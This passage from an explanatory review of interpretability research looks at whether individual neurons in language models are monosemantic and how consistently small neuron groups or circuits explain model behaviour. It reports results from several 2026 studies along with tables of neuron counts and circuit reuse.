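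Voting may also explain some puzzling results from single neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found that zeroing one French neuron did far less harm in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest. If more neurons vote for French in the larger model, removing any one of them would do little harm even if the model relies on the group. Removing them together would test this.

### Does each neuron have one job?

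Cammarata goes further than these experiments and claims that most neurons are already interpretable. On this view, apparent polysemanticity usually comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds others during training, each related to the one before. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would think they were unrelated.

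Superposition predicts that features share a neuron because they rarely occur together, regardless of meaning, while recursive generalization predicts that they share one because they are related. The two accounts also differ about what happens when a network has too few neurons. Cammarata compared a series of image models of different sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, and did not pick up unrelated ones.

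Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. From a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single thing. For example, the weaker activations of a neuron for the *Titanic* include other voyages and steam engines.

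This freedom is a serious problem for the claim, because a determined observer can find a link between almost any two things. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars have in common. If so, the neuron should also respond to V shapes without a cat or a car, and checking this would test the explanation better than judging whether it sounds plausible. In the smallest Pythia model, "prime factors" and "International Coven" activated the same neuron, and it is hard to see what relates the two phrases. The same article reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings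 of leading models.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They grouped each neuron's activations by the neurons that caused them and the neurons that used them, to avoid disputes about which texts belong together. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some were truly polysemantic, including a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

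They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A model that read a description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. This test is easy because even a vague description excludes most random text. In a harder test, the model estimated the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing a removed neuron's strong activations with these estimates repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

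A neuron's effect on the output can be simpler than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama that promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. As with Ait Hou and Hwa's neurons for "bank", a neuron can seem to mix several meanings because they share a word. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of them represent something related to the fact. So a computation can be distributed even if its neurons are individually easy to interpret.

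### How much do small groups explain?

Shilov and colleagues' communities explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the test prompts, at least four layers on 8.7 percent, and at least twelve on 3.3 percent. As a control, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups covered about 3 percent of the prompts, so roughly 7 of the 10.3 percentage points depend on which neurons are grouped together. Even on the explained prompts, the communities account for some layers and not the whole prediction.

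The other 90 percent of predictions may include behaviours that the method missed. It covers only the last token of each prompt, so it can't find groups whose members act at different positions. It also assigns every neuron to just one community at each level of detail. But nobody has shown that these predictions also depend on small groups. Shilov and colleagues speculate that training gives a behaviour its own neurons if it is frequent and needs a precise answer, because this reduces interference from other behaviours. That would fit the capacity theory of superposition well. But frequent behaviours are also easier for the method to find, which could produce the same pattern.

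*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons a model needs for everything it does. It counts the neurons that each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 percent, the rise Goodfire had measured after removing weak activations.

| Model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
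| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons fell with model size, from 38 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3, but the number rose in every model family. This is compatible with a circuit of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement. That circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms, with the other neurons held at their averages, whereas the whole prediction also depends on topic, style and facts. What a part-of-speech probe required differed from what BERT itself required in the same way. Goodfire's figure of 92 percent removed also excludes a block of neurons that Qwen applies to every token. According to inneratom-ai's calculation, the model kept about 18 percent of its active neurons, instead of 8 percent, when that block is included.

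### Do the same neurons handle every example?

A circuit is a useful description of how a model does a task only if the model uses roughly the same neurons from one example to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether models do this on six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 percent of units with the highest attribution scores. The units were either single MLP neurons or larger components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks). They counted a unit as part of the task's circuit if it was selected for at least half of the examples.

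They then set each circuit to zero and compared the drop in accuracy on its own task with the average drop when they removed the other five tasks' circuits. The table gives the results for both attribution methods, an older gradient method and RelP.

| | Larger components | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 89% and 78% | 3.9% and 4.5% |
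| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 and 5.4 points | 29.4 and 26.8 points |

The larger components recur across examples of a task, but they also recur in unrelated tasks. Neurons are much more specific to a task, yet more than 95 percent of those selected for a typical example don't belong to the task's circuit. This is weaker evidence against small groups than it seems, because 10 percent of the neurons in these models is 23,000 to 35,000. Even 4 percent of that is around a thousand recurring neurons, and removing them substantially hurt performance on most tasks. Most of the other selected neurons may matter very little. But neurons were still reused far less than the larger components when Li and Subramani selected only the top 1 percent, so the size of the selection can't fully explain the low reuse.

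If several combinations of neurons can produce the same answer, as in redundant voting, different examples may rely on different combinations. A task such as answering science questions also covers many kinds of problem, whereas Arora and colleagues' sentences followed four templates. Shilov and colleagues found consistent communities partly because they searched for neurons that recur together.

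Which neurons end up in a circuit also depends on the attribution method. For the same task, the neuron circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 0.16 on the measure that Fan and colleagues used to compare neuron rankings in BERT. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific to a task as circuits of neurons, and only slightly more consistent from one example to the next.
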